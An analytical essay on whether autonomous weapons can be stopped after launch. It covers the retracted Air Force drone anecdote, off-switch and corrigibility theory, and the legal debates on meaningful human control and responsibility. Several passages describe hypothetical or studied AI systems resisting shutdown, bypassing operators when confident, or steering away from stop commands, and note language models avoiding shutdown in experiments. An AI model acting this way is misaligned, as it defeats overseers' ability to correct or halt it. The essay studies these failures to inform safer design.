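The events in the best-known story about a weapon resisting its operator never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulation in which a drone scored points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but its operator sometimes told it not to attack. According to the news site Verdict, he said the drone killed the operator "because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". The BBC's report, *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*, adds that in his account the drone had been trained not to kill the operator and destroyed the communication tower instead.

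The story spread quickly, and Hamilton then said he "mis-spoke". Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that the Royal Aeronautical Society added a notice to its website on 2 June explaining that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Hamilton said the Air Force had never run the experiment, though he still considered the outcome plausible. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation had taken place. Reuters' *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical* (2023) notes that people kept sharing the story online after the correction.

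So the story is not evidence of how any drone behaves, but as a thought experiment it illustrates why it is hard to remove an incentive by punishing one result of it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) had already argued that such penalties lead a capable system to search for something the penalty does not cover, such as attacking the tower in Hamilton's account. The story also assumes that the drone could attack anything. A weapon whose target profiles covered only missile sites could not have selected the operator or the tower.

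### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a robot would do better by not disabling its off switch. They modeled this as a game in which the robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is.

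Suppose an attack is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the weapon defers to a person who knows which it is, that person will allow the good attack and stop the bad one. The expected results are:

- act: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- abort: 0
- defer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring to an informed person is never worse than the other two options, whatever the numbers. Let *U* be the value of the attack. The person allows it if *U* is positive and stops it otherwise, so deferring always yields the larger of *U* and 0. The average of these results must be at least as high as the average from always acting or always aborting:

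*E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)*

The robot gains from deferring whenever it is unsure whether *U* is positive or negative, because the person's choice reveals the sign. It therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working, even without a rule against disabling it.

A weapon's link may fail, however. If the link works with probability *q* and the attack otherwise proceeds, deferring yields

*6q − 2(1 − q) = 8q − 2*

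Deferring yields less than 0 when *q* is under 0.25, so aborting is then better. After the last human stop, no order can take effect in time, so *q* is 0. Deferring then yields −2, the same as attacking. It gives no protection, and the weapon has to abort by itself.

Designers could instead make the weapon abort if it gets no answer. Deferring then yields 6*q*, which is never worse than aborting at once. But this design can give the software a reason to bypass the operator when an attack looks promising. Suppose the attack is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Attacking at once yields an expected 4, and waiting for permission yields 8*q*. If *q* is below 0.5, software that maximises the expected result will attack without asking. An enemy who jammed most of the messages would then make the weapon stop consulting its operator. The duty to wait should therefore be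 a fixed rule that the software cannot weigh against the value of the attack.

### Confident machines and mistaken people

The argument for deferring to people is also weaker when they make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler. They think it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

A confident system can treat a competent operator in much the same way. Suppose the software estimates a 99 percent chance that an attack is rightful, with the same values of +10 and −20. Acting yields an expected value of 9.7, and deferring to a perfect operator yields 9.9. Deferring becomes worse than acting if the operator chooses wrongly more than about 2 percent of the time. Overriding the operator would then be reasonable if the 99 percent estimate were accurate, but a classifier can be just as confident when it mistakes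 a bus for a truck.

Designers cannot solve this by making the software uncertain about everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies defers more but is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Deferring also helps little when the operator cannot see the target. If such an operator stopped half of all attacks at random, deferring in the first example would yield −1, which is worse than aborting.

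In the game, the person's decision is also the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources, a robot might disable the switch, learn more, and only then decide whether to act. Later researchers relaxed some of the other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, because the original assumptions about both are typically unrealistic. Garber and colleagues extended the game to cases where the two sides have different information. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), they found that private information can lead even a robot with the right goal to resist shutdown.

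A weapon and its operator could easily disagree about a target. An operator with blurred video may order a munition to stop because its target looks like a bus, while the munition's radar data indicate a tank. If the radar is right, obeying wastes the attack. But the software cannot be sure its reading is correct, and the operator may know something the munition's sensors cannot detect, such as a ceasefire. The weapon should obey, because a wrongful attack is much worse than a wasted one.

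The theorem's most important assumption is that the robot already pursues the person's interests. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes building such a robot as a difficult open problem. The munition that flies behind the hill pursues a score instead, so the theorem does not apply to it.

### Learning without learning to avoid the stop

Interruptions can teach a system the wrong behavior even if its rewards are correct. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and then a person has to switch the robot off and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes therefore earns only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors and sort, even though the person only meant to keep it dry.

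Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if it learns to behave as though nobody will interrupt it again. Whether it does depends on the learning method. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate an action's value as its immediate reward plus the value of what comes next. Q-learning assumes that the best available action comes next, even if the system did something else. Sarsa uses the action the system actually took, including one that a person forced on it.

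Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for finishing a task and 0 if an operator stops it, which happens half the time. Q-learning assigns the direct route a value of 10, but Sarsa assigns it 5. If a detour that avoids the operator has a reward of 7, only Sarsa will learn to take it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa is not. They repair Sarsa by having it learn from the action it would have chosen without the interruption.

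The conditions are hard to meet in a weapon. The reward has to be correct, the robot must be able to get from any situation to any other, and it has to keep trying every action. A munition that has exploded cannot try anything else, so this kind of learning would have to happen in simulation. The robot must also ignore some stop commands at random, or it may never explore what happens after the point where people usually stop it. Ignoring them may be acceptable in a simulator, but certainly not in an armed weapon. The proof still holds if the share of ignored commands shrinks towards zero, but under one of the paper's schedules, with its constant set to 1, the robot would still ignore about 7 percent of stop commands after a million steps. A smaller constant would reduce this share but slow the learning.

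A simpler solution is to finish the learning before launch, freeze the software and add a stop command that overrides it. Orseau and Armstrong say this would work, and that the real difficulty arises when a system keeps learning while people interrupt it. Their result is another reason not to let a weapon learn during its mission.

A safely interruptible munition plans as if nobody will stop it, so it has no reason to save fuel for the flight home, and an abort may leave it unable to reach anywhere safe. Orseau and Armstrong leave open how a system could prepare for a scheduled interruption without trying to avoid it, and whether all learning methods are easy to make safely interruptible. They give policy search as an uncertain case. This method adjusts behaviour directly, and developers now use it widely.

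### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues call a system "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or switch it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, and repairs its safety measures if they fail, or at least reports the failure. It must also preserve people's ability to stop it when it changes itself or creates new systems. In a group of weapons, for example, a munition that directs others would have to pass on a stop command.

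One way to make a system accept a stop command is to reward it for stopping, but the reward must equal the expected value of completing the mission. Suppose completing the mission is worth 10. If stopping on command is worth 4, the system gains by preventing the command. If stopping is worth 15, the system gains by provoking the command, perhaps by alarming the operator. If stopping is worth 10, it gains nothing by doing either, a solution known as utility indifference. The mission's expected value changes as the mission proceeds, so the reward has to change with it.

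Soares and colleagues show that utility indifference still fails, because an indifferent system will not give up even a little of anything else it values to keep its stop mechanism working. In their example, a system that writes the control software for heavy construction machines has no reason to spend even a moment making them respond to a shutdown command.

The system also plans as though nobody will press the stop button, which can lead it to trigger a stop itself. Suppose it will receive a reward of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, for an expected reward of 5. It could build an arm that presses the button after tails. If it counts only the cases in which the button is not pressed, its expected reward rises to 10, so it builds the arm. A munition with this flaw might provoke a stop whenever its mission was going badly.

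Stopping can be dangerous, as when heavy machinery halts abruptly near people or an armed munition breaks off its attack over a town. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, treat corrigibility as following a person's instructions without influencing that person inappropriately. According to *Corrigibility Transformation*, their requirements include keeping the person informed enough to request a shutdown when it would help, and ensuring that the shutdown causes no harm. Both requirements are relevant to weapons, whose operators may be unable to see the target.

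*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria across a broad class of problems if the system simply maximises its total reward. *The Oversight Game* describes an alternative by Nayebi, which ranks goals in strict order so that no gain on a lower goal can make up for a loss on a higher one. *Corrigibility Transformation* gives a method, applicable to any goal, for making a system accept shutdown without trying to prevent or cause it, and an extension covers new systems that the original system creates. These are mathematical results for idealised systems, and they do not show that a weapon with faulty sensors and a jammed link would behave as intended.

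Thorstad doubts that the problem is as hard as many researchers think, and warns that some solutions make systems less useful. For example, a method by Cullen and colleagues trains a system to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In a simple game where pressing a button extends play from two steps to five, such a system presses it only about half the time, even if the extra steps would let it collect many more coins. A munition trained this way would have less reason to avoid a stop, but might end half its searches early. For a weapon, that drawback seems to outweigh the benefit, since a preset time limit already prevents it from prolonging its mission.

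Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Krakovna and Kramár, which implies that systems are likely to avoid shutdown in some new situations. The theorem assumes that a system's training is no guide to how it will behave in situations it has not encountered. Thorstad replies that a model which has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. Learning does usually carry over to similar cases, but the software that ran past the moved coin shows that this can fail when two goals always coincided in training. A weapon that always obeyed stop commands in tests might have learned to obey them only under test conditions.

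Some language models have avoided shutdown in experiments, but clearer instructions often reduced or eliminated the behaviour, according to Thorstad.

### Stop commands that may be false

A weapon that obeyed every stop command would also obey the enemy's, so designers can require a digital signature, a code that only someone with the right secret key can produce. Orseau and Armstrong mention a signed message as one way to interrupt a system, and say that the aim is not to let just anyone interrupt it at any time. A good signature makes forgery very difficult, but a genuine command may fail the check, for example because interference has damaged the message.

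The earlier threshold rule also applies to a stop command that the weapon cannot verify. Suppose the attack is wrongful if and only if the command is genuine. Under the 10 percent threshold from the rule's first example, the weapon should continue only if the probability that the command is genuine is below 10 percent. It should therefore obey unless it has strong evidence that the command is forged.

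An enemy can exploit this rule by sending many false commands. Suppose operators try to stop five of 100 attacks and their messages arrive damaged, while the enemy sends unverifiable commands to the other 95 weapons. Each command is 5 percent likely to be genuine, so under the rule the weapons would ignore all of them, including the five from their own operators. If there is time, a weapon should instead hold and ask for confirmation.

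How much a forged stop command helps an enemy depends on the weapon's lost-link rule, which sets what it does when it loses contact. If the weapon aborts whenever it loses contact, the enemy can already end the attack by jamming, so it gains little from a weapon that obeys unverified stop commands. If the weapon may continue without a link, a forged command can end an attack that jamming would not. Commanders then have a stronger military reason to require a digital signature, but the weapon would also reject a genuine stop command whose signature was damaged in transmission, harming people the command would have saved.

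Designers should require more proof of authenticity for an order to attack or extend a mission than for an order to stop, because a false stop order wastes a mission, while a false attack order may kill civilians. Learning software should not judge whether a stop command is genuine. If its training rewarded completed attacks, it would also reward classifying the operator's real stop commands as forgeries.

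Requiring signed commands also excludes the people best placed to see a mistake. A bus driver or a nurse at a field hospital may see the munition coming, but without a key they cannot send it a command it will accept.

### Whether weapons in use could resist

Colijn and Podar claimed in 2025 that autonomous weapons may actively resist shutdown commands under specific conditions. They support this by citing Soares and colleagues and describing an invented scenario in which commanders try to recall a weapon after a situation has calmed down, but the weapon carries on because the recall contradicts its objective to "defend at all costs". Colijn and Podar cite no test or real case in which a weapon did this.

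Soares and colleagues give little support for applying the claim to existing weapons. They write that it is straightforward to make simple systems shut down at the press of a button, and that problems emerge only when a system has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider options such as disabling the shutdown code or manipulating its programmers. The scenario may not describe learned resistance. If designers ranked defence above recall, the weapon would be ignoring the command by design, and they could fix this by reversing the ranking.

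A weapon can learn to avoid being stopped only if its behaviour depends on a score that falls when someone stops it, and if it can do something that makes a stop less likely. A munition that flies a fixed search pattern and attacks whatever matches a radar profile does not meet these conditions. There seems to be no public report of a fielded weapon that has learned to avoid a stop command, though militaries publish too little about their software for outsiders to rule this out for every weapon. The known difficulties with stopping weapons are much more ordinary, such as jammed links, late orders and operators who cannot see the target.

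The claim is more plausible for planned systems that would learn during a mission or work out their own attack from a broad goal. Such a system might not need the general intelligence Soares and colleagues had in mind. The munition behind the hill only needs navigation software that learns from completed attacks. Engineers could look for this by comparing how often the link fails on learned and fixed routes over the same ground. If it fails on 15 percent of the learned routes and 5 percent of the fixed ones, the software may be exploiting gaps in coverage, or it may only have found shorter routes that happen to have poor reception.

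The learning software could not disable a separate stop mechanism that it cannot change, but it could still fly the weapon where the stop command does not arrive. Designers would also have to make sure losing the link never improves the score. In the hill example, they could award no points in training for an attack completed without a link, so the hill route would score −1 and the direct route 7.

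## Whether control exercised before launch is enough

A weapon that obeys every stop command may still fly where no command can reach it, and some weapons have no receiver for one. People can control such an attack only before launch. The oldest dispute about autonomous weapons is probably whether this can amount to meaningful human control, and the two sides disagree less than they appear to.

### Control as an earlier decision

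In 2015 AIV and CAVV argued that a commander can control an attack that nobody is able to call off. Their argument has four steps:

1. A person controls an attack by making an informed, conscious decision to use force. This does not require perfect knowledge of the target.
2. Before launch, a commander can learn enough about the type of target, the weapon and the area to judge whether the attack will be lawful.
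3. After launch, the weapon only applies rules that people wrote, within limits that people set.
4. The commander who decides to launch therefore controls the attack, even if the weapon cannot be recalled.

The advisers support the first step by pointing out that pilots often rely on instruments to fire at aircraft they never see, and that people have fought without a live view of the target since the catapult. They were replying to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons. ICRAC had told a CCW meeting in 2014 that commanders need full awareness of the target area and "a means for the rapid suspension or abortion of the attack".

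In the advisers' view, an operator who presses a button whenever it lights up, with no other information, has no control. They would allow a launch only if it is almost certain that the attack will not violate the law of war. The commander must also be able to foresee what might happen, but need not know exactly what will.

Hepworth and colleagues, who want to replace human control with human command, take a similar view of the commander's role. They cite Australian military doctrine, in which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability. But this kind of command relies on subordinates who use their initiative when the plan no longer fits the situation. A lieutenant who finds refugees on a road can hold fire without asking anyone, whereas a munition can do so only if its software recognises the refugees.

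### Control as the ability to intervene

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a 2019 report for ICRAC, begin with what human control is for. They think it should keep a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians, ensure that someone can be held responsible, and leave decisions about people's lives to a moral agent instead of a machine. Their case against relying on the launch decision runs roughly as follows:

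1. Human control is meaningful only if it does these three things.
2. The facts that make an attack lawful can change between launch and impact.
3. People can respond to a change only if they learn of it and can still intervene.
4. Someone must therefore be able to intervene for as long as the facts can change.

They accept that planning before launch can give people some control over an attack on a target they have already located. It helps much less when the weapon has to find its own target, especially if it loiters. A state has a duty of care towards civilians, and it gives up the means of fulfilling that duty when it launches a weapon that nobody can influence. The campaign group Article 36 likewise wants human control over each attack.

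But Amoroso and Tamburrini do not require that a person be able to stop the attack in every case. They argue that a person should normally choose each target, but that states could agree on exceptions in which a person only approves the software's choice, for example when planners have already selected the target or the area is as empty as the high seas. For purely defensive systems such as Iron Dome, a supervisor with a veto may be enough. They accept a weapon that nobody supervises only if its limits in space and time are so tight that every targeting decision is "entirely and reliably traceable" to people.

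The exception for defensive systems fits the argument poorly. Amoroso and Tamburrini concede that some of these systems may have to react faster than a person can follow, in which case a human veto would come too late. The exception may still be sensible, because an incoming shell cannot surrender or become a civilian object. But that justification relies on the facts not changing, which is also why the Dutch advisers trust the launch decision.

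The demand for a moral agent does not depend on changing facts. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that people attacked by a machine cannot appeal to the humanity they share with the attacker. Someone under artillery fire from 20 kilometres away cannot do so either, so the argument would also rule out artillery unless the gunner's decision to fire meets the demand. If it does, a commander's decision to launch an autonomous weapon might meet it too. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, opposed fully autonomous weapons even if they would save lives. Yet according to AIV and CAVV, he thought an assessment made in advance, for a defined area and a limited time, could be a useful way to understand human control.

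### How the Dutch advisers changed their position

In 2015 AIV and CAVV saw no need for new law on meaningful human control and suggested an interpretative guide instead. In an update written ahead of a CCW conference in late 2021, they urged the Dutch government to pursue an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons. Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) had also called for a binding duty to retain human control, on the grounds that the strategic and ethical risks of unrestricted autonomy outweigh its military benefits.

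The update uses the five-level scale that Amoroso and Tamburrini had used to criticise the earlier report. The advisers now say that weapons at the fifth level, which have no human involvement after activation, are incompatible with the law of war. The fifth level fairly describes the Harpy and the sort of weapon the advisers had been prepared to accept in 2015.

It is hard to tell how far they moved. They write that the law has not changed and that they already opposed fully autonomous weapons in 2015. One passage describes the forbidden weapons as those that learn their own rules and attack without human involvement "or without the possibility of human intervention". If a weapon has to learn its own rules to fall under the ban, the Harpy remains lawful, which would fit the update's description of it as semi-autonomous. But if it is enough that people cannot stop the attack, the Harpy is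 banned.

The update's practical advice is closer to the critics' position. It accepts far-reaching autonomy only for short missions in small areas, because civilians may arrive during a long mission. It also says operators should be able to watch remotely and intervene, especially when the weapon may kill people. But the update holds that the more autonomous a weapon is, the earlier in the decision-making process human control should come. The critics would disagree, because they think operators of the most autonomous weapons have the greatest need for a way to intervene later.

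### A ten-second flight

The dispute is easier to judge in particular attacks. Suppose a soldier identifies a tank and fires a missile that takes ten seconds to reach it. Like an artillery shell, the missile can't be recalled, but its flight is short enough for the soldier to check for buses before firing. A communication link to the missile would add little, because the operator in the earlier example needed 13 seconds to stop an attack, which is longer than the flight.

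Both sides accept this attack, and Amoroso and Tamburrini place it at their highest level of human control because a person picked the target. They give the same rating to a salvo of missiles fired at a specific line of tanks, although the missiles divide the tanks among themselves.

Amoroso and Tamburrini do not think a short flight always makes control before launch sufficient. The British Brimstone missile can search a box on the map for targets. Because it cannot loiter, it will be wasted if the box is empty, so the operator must believe there is a target there before launching. The missile still selects what to hit, however. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case and would not make an exception for it. They note that an early version of Brimstone could only search for targets this way and was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air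 Force asked for a modification that let a person select the target with a laser.

Their refusal seems too strict if someone can see the whole box and sees only tanks in it, but much more reasonable if the box contains buildings or vehicles that nobody has looked at.

### A six-hour search

Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition at noon to search a road for military trucks until six. The munition has no communications link, and reconnaissance has found no civilians on the road. At three, refugees begin to use the road in trucks and farm vehicles.

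Even a well-founded judgement about the road becomes less reliable with time. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in any hour that civilians will start using it. (The figure is invented.) The chance that the road is still clear after *t* hours is then

*0.95ᵗ*

| Time since launch | Chance that civilians have begun to use the road |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | about 1 in 7,000 |
| 12 minutes | 1% |
| 1 hour | 5% |
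| 6 hours | 26% |

This launch was wrong by the Dutch advisers' standard, because a 74 percent chance that the road stays clear is far from almost certain. The strongest argument for requiring that people be able to stop an attack after launch comes from launches that meet the standard. Suppose the commander had good reason to expect no traffic, perhaps because a bridge was down, but the refugees found a ford. The launch would be permissible, yet the refugees would be in just as much danger, and nobody could do anything for them until the munition ran out of fuel.

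The requirement lets an enemy end the search by jamming the link. A commander could reduce this weakness by launching the munition for six hours but giving it permission to attack for only ten minutes at a time. Someone would have to check the road before renewing the permission, and the munition would abort if no renewal arrived. The chance that civilians appear at some point in the afternoon would still be 26 percent, but they would be exposed for at most ten minutes after arriving, provided the next check found them. The munition would need only brief contact every ten minutes instead of a continuous link. This arrangement therefore seems better than either an unsupervised search or a rule that the link must never fail.

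### A recall button and no picture

In the last case the operator can recall the munition at any time but receives no picture or other information from it. Neither side would consider this ability to intervene enough for control. Amoroso and Tamburrini want operators to receive information they can understand, along with the reasons for what the weapon is about to do. For the Dutch advisers, this recall button would be much like the button that lights up.

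A recall button can still help an operator who cannot see the target. An aid agency may telephone to say that refugees are on the road, or headquarters may announce a ceasefire. The button's usefulness then depends on the operator's other sources, so a military that relies on it should work out who would send such messages and how long they would take to reach the operator. If no one is watching the road, the attack depends on what the commander knew at launch, and the button should not make anyone more willing to approve the attack.

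### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Under the law of war, an attack must sometimes be stopped because the facts have changed or turn out to be different. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or is under special protection, as a hospital is, or that the attack may be expected to do excessive harm to civilians.

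Lawyers disagree about whether the duty to cancel or suspend an attack, in Article 57(2)(b), obliges armies to build weapons that somebody can stop. The preceding clause, on checking targets and choosing weapons, applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Article 57(2)(b) does not specify who must act, so it seems to cover the people who carry out the attack too. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to those with the "authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack". On that reading, nobody breaches the duty when a munition without a link attacks refugees, because nobody could have stopped it.

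The British reading is sensible because a duty to do the impossible is pointless. A general requirement for a stop mechanism would also have outlawed shells and bullets, which the states that negotiated the protocol in the 1970s plainly did not intend.

But an army could then escape the duty by buying weapons without a radio link. We blame a driver who removes his brakes, even though he then cannot stop. Customary law offers some support for this objection. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary rules places the duty on each party to the conflict, which must do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend such an attack. Fitting a radio is often feasible for a state, even if the operator can no longer stop a particular munition.

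Other parts of Article 57 probably restrict these weapons more. When choosing weapons, attackers must take all feasible precautions to avoid, or at least minimise, incidental harm to civilians. If two munitions could do the job and only one has a communications link, it should be hard to justify sending the other to search a road for six hours. The choice hardly matters for a ten-second flight. This reading allows some weapons that lack a way to stop the attack, but it requires a stronger reason for using them when the attack will last longer and more civilians might arrive.

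AIV and CAVV dealt with the duty to cancel an attack by restricting launches. They wrote in 2015 that for the next ten years autonomous weapons would in most cases be unable to judge for themselves when to cancel. They allowed launches only where a violation was almost certain not to occur, so a commander who followed their advice would hardly ever need to cancel. This is a reasonable way to respect the purpose of the rule, but it fails when something happens that careful people did not expect, which is the situation the rule exists for.

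### To whom it must become apparent

Suppose the munition's camera films the refugees at five past three, with mattresses tied to the roofs of their vehicles. Anyone watching would see at once that they are refugees, but the software classifies the vehicles as military trucks with 92 percent confidence, and no person receives the pictures. It is unclear whether the convoy's civilian status has become "apparent" under Article 57(2)(b).

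If "apparent" refers only to what people actually realise, nothing has become apparent and the duty to stop the attack never arises. An army could then reduce its legal obligations by designing weapons that send back as little information as possible.

The law binds states and people, so it is hard to argue that the fact must become apparent to the weapon rather than to a person. Software that assigns a vehicle a 6 percent probability of being civilian has not realised anything. Reading the law that way would also reward states for using poor software, since a classifier that never recognises refugees would never trigger the duty.

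On a better reading, a fact is apparent if it would have been apparent to a reasonable person who had the information collected by the attacker's equipment. The state would then have to answer for what its weapon's pictures showed, even if it had arranged for nobody to see them. This standard needs a limit, because a fleet of munitions may record thousands of hours of film and a civilian may be a few pixels in one frame. The word "apparent" suggests something that a person would notice without a long search. That would include the mattresses but not farm workers inside a covered truck, however good the camera.

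Suppose a munition aborts its attack when its run-time monitor calculates at least a 20 percent probability that civilians are present. The engineers who set that threshold have decided in advance what counts as "apparent", so military lawyers should help choose it.

### Who answers for the harm

Suppose the munition hits the refugees at four o'clock. Nobody could have stopped it by then, so any blame must rest on what people did earlier. In 2015 AIV and CAVV argued that accountability moves to the commander who decided to launch, and potentially to the person who activated the weapon.

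Under Dutch criminal law, a commander is reckless if he knowingly accepts a substantial risk that his actions will lead to a war crime. A commander who knew of the 26 percent figure and launched anyway would be at serious risk of being found reckless. The advisers add that using a weapon in a type of situation it was not developed for, or leaving it to badly trained operators, could also show that he accepted such a risk. A long interval between launch and attack calls for more restraint and does not excuse him.

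The International Criminal Court might be unable to convict the same commander. Its statute requires that a person mean to cause a result or know that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events", and a one-in-four chance does not meet that standard. According to the advisers, most scholars think this excludes recklessness, though the court's own judgments are inconsistent. The advisers also explain that the doctrine of command responsibility is of little use here, because it punishes officers who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, and an officer cannot punish a munition.

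A commander who carelessly failed to ask about refugees may be in a better legal position than one who asked, learned of the risk and went ahead. AIV and CAVV note in their update that international criminal law has not adopted negligence as a basis for liability, and they raise the possibility of changing this. That change would give commanders one less reason to avoid asking. Under military law, an army can discipline a commander even if he or she has committed no crime.

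The designers made some of the most important choices, including the alarm threshold and whether to fit a link. But according to the update, courts probably could not often hold them criminally liable, because an accident usually results from a mixture of design, human error and circumstances. Civil claims for negligence may be easier. Investigators would need a record of what the weapon detected, but a munition destroys that record when it explodes unless it has already transmitted the data.

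A state is in a different position because it can be responsible without intent. The 2015 report cites a claims commission that held Eritrea responsible for a bombing raid on Mekele, in Ethiopia, because it had used "utterly inexperienced" pilots. A state that deployed a poorly tested weapon could be responsible on similar grounds. The update goes further and suggests strict liability, under which a state would pay for damage caused by technical defects even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Space law already imposes strict liability for some activities, but extending it to weapons would take a new treaty. The state would still owe nothing for harm from a lawful attack on a military target.

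Strict liability would make survivors more likely to receive compensation and give states a reason to demand better weapons, but it would not identify anyone who did wrong. Survivors might also struggle to find a court that would hear their claims, since states can often claim immunity from foreign courts.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that some autonomous weapons would leave nobody whom we could fairly hold responsible. He imagines an aircraft directed by advanced AI that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. His argument goes through the candidates in turn:

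- The programmers may have warned that the system could choose wrong targets, and the more it learns and decides for itself, the less its choices are theirs.
- The commander ordered the mission but could not predict or control what the machine would choose.
- The machine cannot be responsible, because we cannot meaningfully punish something that does not suffer.

Sparrow also holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. If so, using such weapons is wrong even when they rarely make mistakes.

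The Dutch advisers' reply, that responsibility moves to the launch decision, works well for a weapon like the Harpy, because its criteria are fixed and a commander can find out roughly how it will behave. The reply works less well for the machine Sparrow had in mind, which chooses for reasons of its own. The advisers conceded in 2015 that a true gap in responsibility could arise with weapons that adapt and attack targets nobody had programmed or anticipated.

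Champagne and Tonkens proposed another reply in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015). A person of high enough rank could agree beforehand to accept responsibility for whatever the weapon does. This would at least make someone think hard before agreeing. But agreeing to take the blame does not make a person blameworthy, and an army could end up keeping an officer mainly to take the punishment.

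Simpson and Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), compare weapons with other engineered products, such as bridges, for which society sets a tolerable failure rate. If a bridge meets that standard and still collapses, there may be nobody to blame and nothing unjust about that. They think the same could hold for a sufficiently reliable weapon. The comparison helpfully draws attention to whoever sets the tolerable rate. It is weaker on fairness, because people who use a bridge also benefit from it, while the refugees get nothing from the munition.

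Gaps can also arise without any advanced AI, simply because many people share the work. Suppose ten people, from the programmer to the officer who chose the road, each accept an independent 1 percent chance of a mistake that would lead to a wrongful attack. None of them has taken a substantial risk, yet the chance of at least one such mistake is

*1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 percent*

The advisers' update says it is "quite possible" that nobody will be legally liable, because each person did their own job properly. That is a considerable retreat from the 2015 claim that accountability only shifts. An army could close much of this gap by making one named person responsible for the total risk of each mission and giving that person the power to refuse the mission.

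### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for control, neither of which depends on when a person acts. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

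They adapted both conditions from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, a person can be responsible for an act even if they could not have done otherwise, as long as the act came from a process that responds to reasons and that the person has made their own. Similarly, a person who launches a weapon could be responsible for its attack even after losing the ability to stop it.

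We can test whether a weapon tracks its commander's reasons by asking whether the attack would change if the facts did. If the commander does not want to kill refugees, and the munition attacks as before when refugees appear on the road, it is not tracking his reasons, however carefully he chose the limits. The ten-second missile passes fairly easily because hardly any relevant fact can change during its flight. The weapon with a recall button but no picture passes if a ceasefire is declared, because the operator would hear about it, but fails if refugees appear, unless somebody calls the operator to report them.

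The test applies to the whole system of people and machines, so a system can fail it even with a person involved. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, but their training and display made them unlikely to respond to the fact that the aircraft was friendly. Tracing was also weak, because the crew did not understand how broad the software's criteria were.

One of the two conditions can also be met without the other. A commander may know exactly how often a munition mistakes buses for trucks and accept full responsibility for launching it. This satisfies the tracing condition, but the munition will still hit a bus that it mistakes for a truck.

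The account does not settle whose reasons count. A weapon that tracked a murderous commander's reasons would hardly be under the kind of control worth having. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to avoid this problem by specifying relevant moral reasons, but people at war disagree about which reasons those are. Both conditions can also be met to different degrees, and there is no agreed way to measure them.

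A weapon that reliably recognised refugees and held fire would satisfy the tracking condition even if no person could stop it. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still object that a machine was making the decision. The Dutch advisers would have to accept that a careful commander with a weapon less able to recognise refugees had not been in control, even though he did everything they asked. But no weapon is known to recognise civilians that reliably, so an attack on a road that refugees might use can be adjusted to their arrival only if a person is watching and can still call it off.

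## The rules states have proposed and agreed

No treaty requires that anyone be able to call off an autonomous weapon's attack. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014, and they agree that the existing law of war applies to these weapons. They disagree about whether to add new rules and how much those rules should require after launch.

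### China's five criteria

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should ban, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. It lists five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

- Lethality: it carries a sufficiently lethal payload.
- Autonomy: no person intervenes or exercises control at any point during its task.
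- Impossibility of termination: nobody can end the operation once it has started.
- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its capabilities beyond human expectations.

China suggests that states could ban weapons with all five characteristics, as they banned blinding lasers in an earlier CCW protocol. Requiring all five makes the ban very narrow. It would not cover a munition that learns in flight to attack things nobody expected and kills whoever it finds, if the munition has a stop switch that lets someone terminate the operation.

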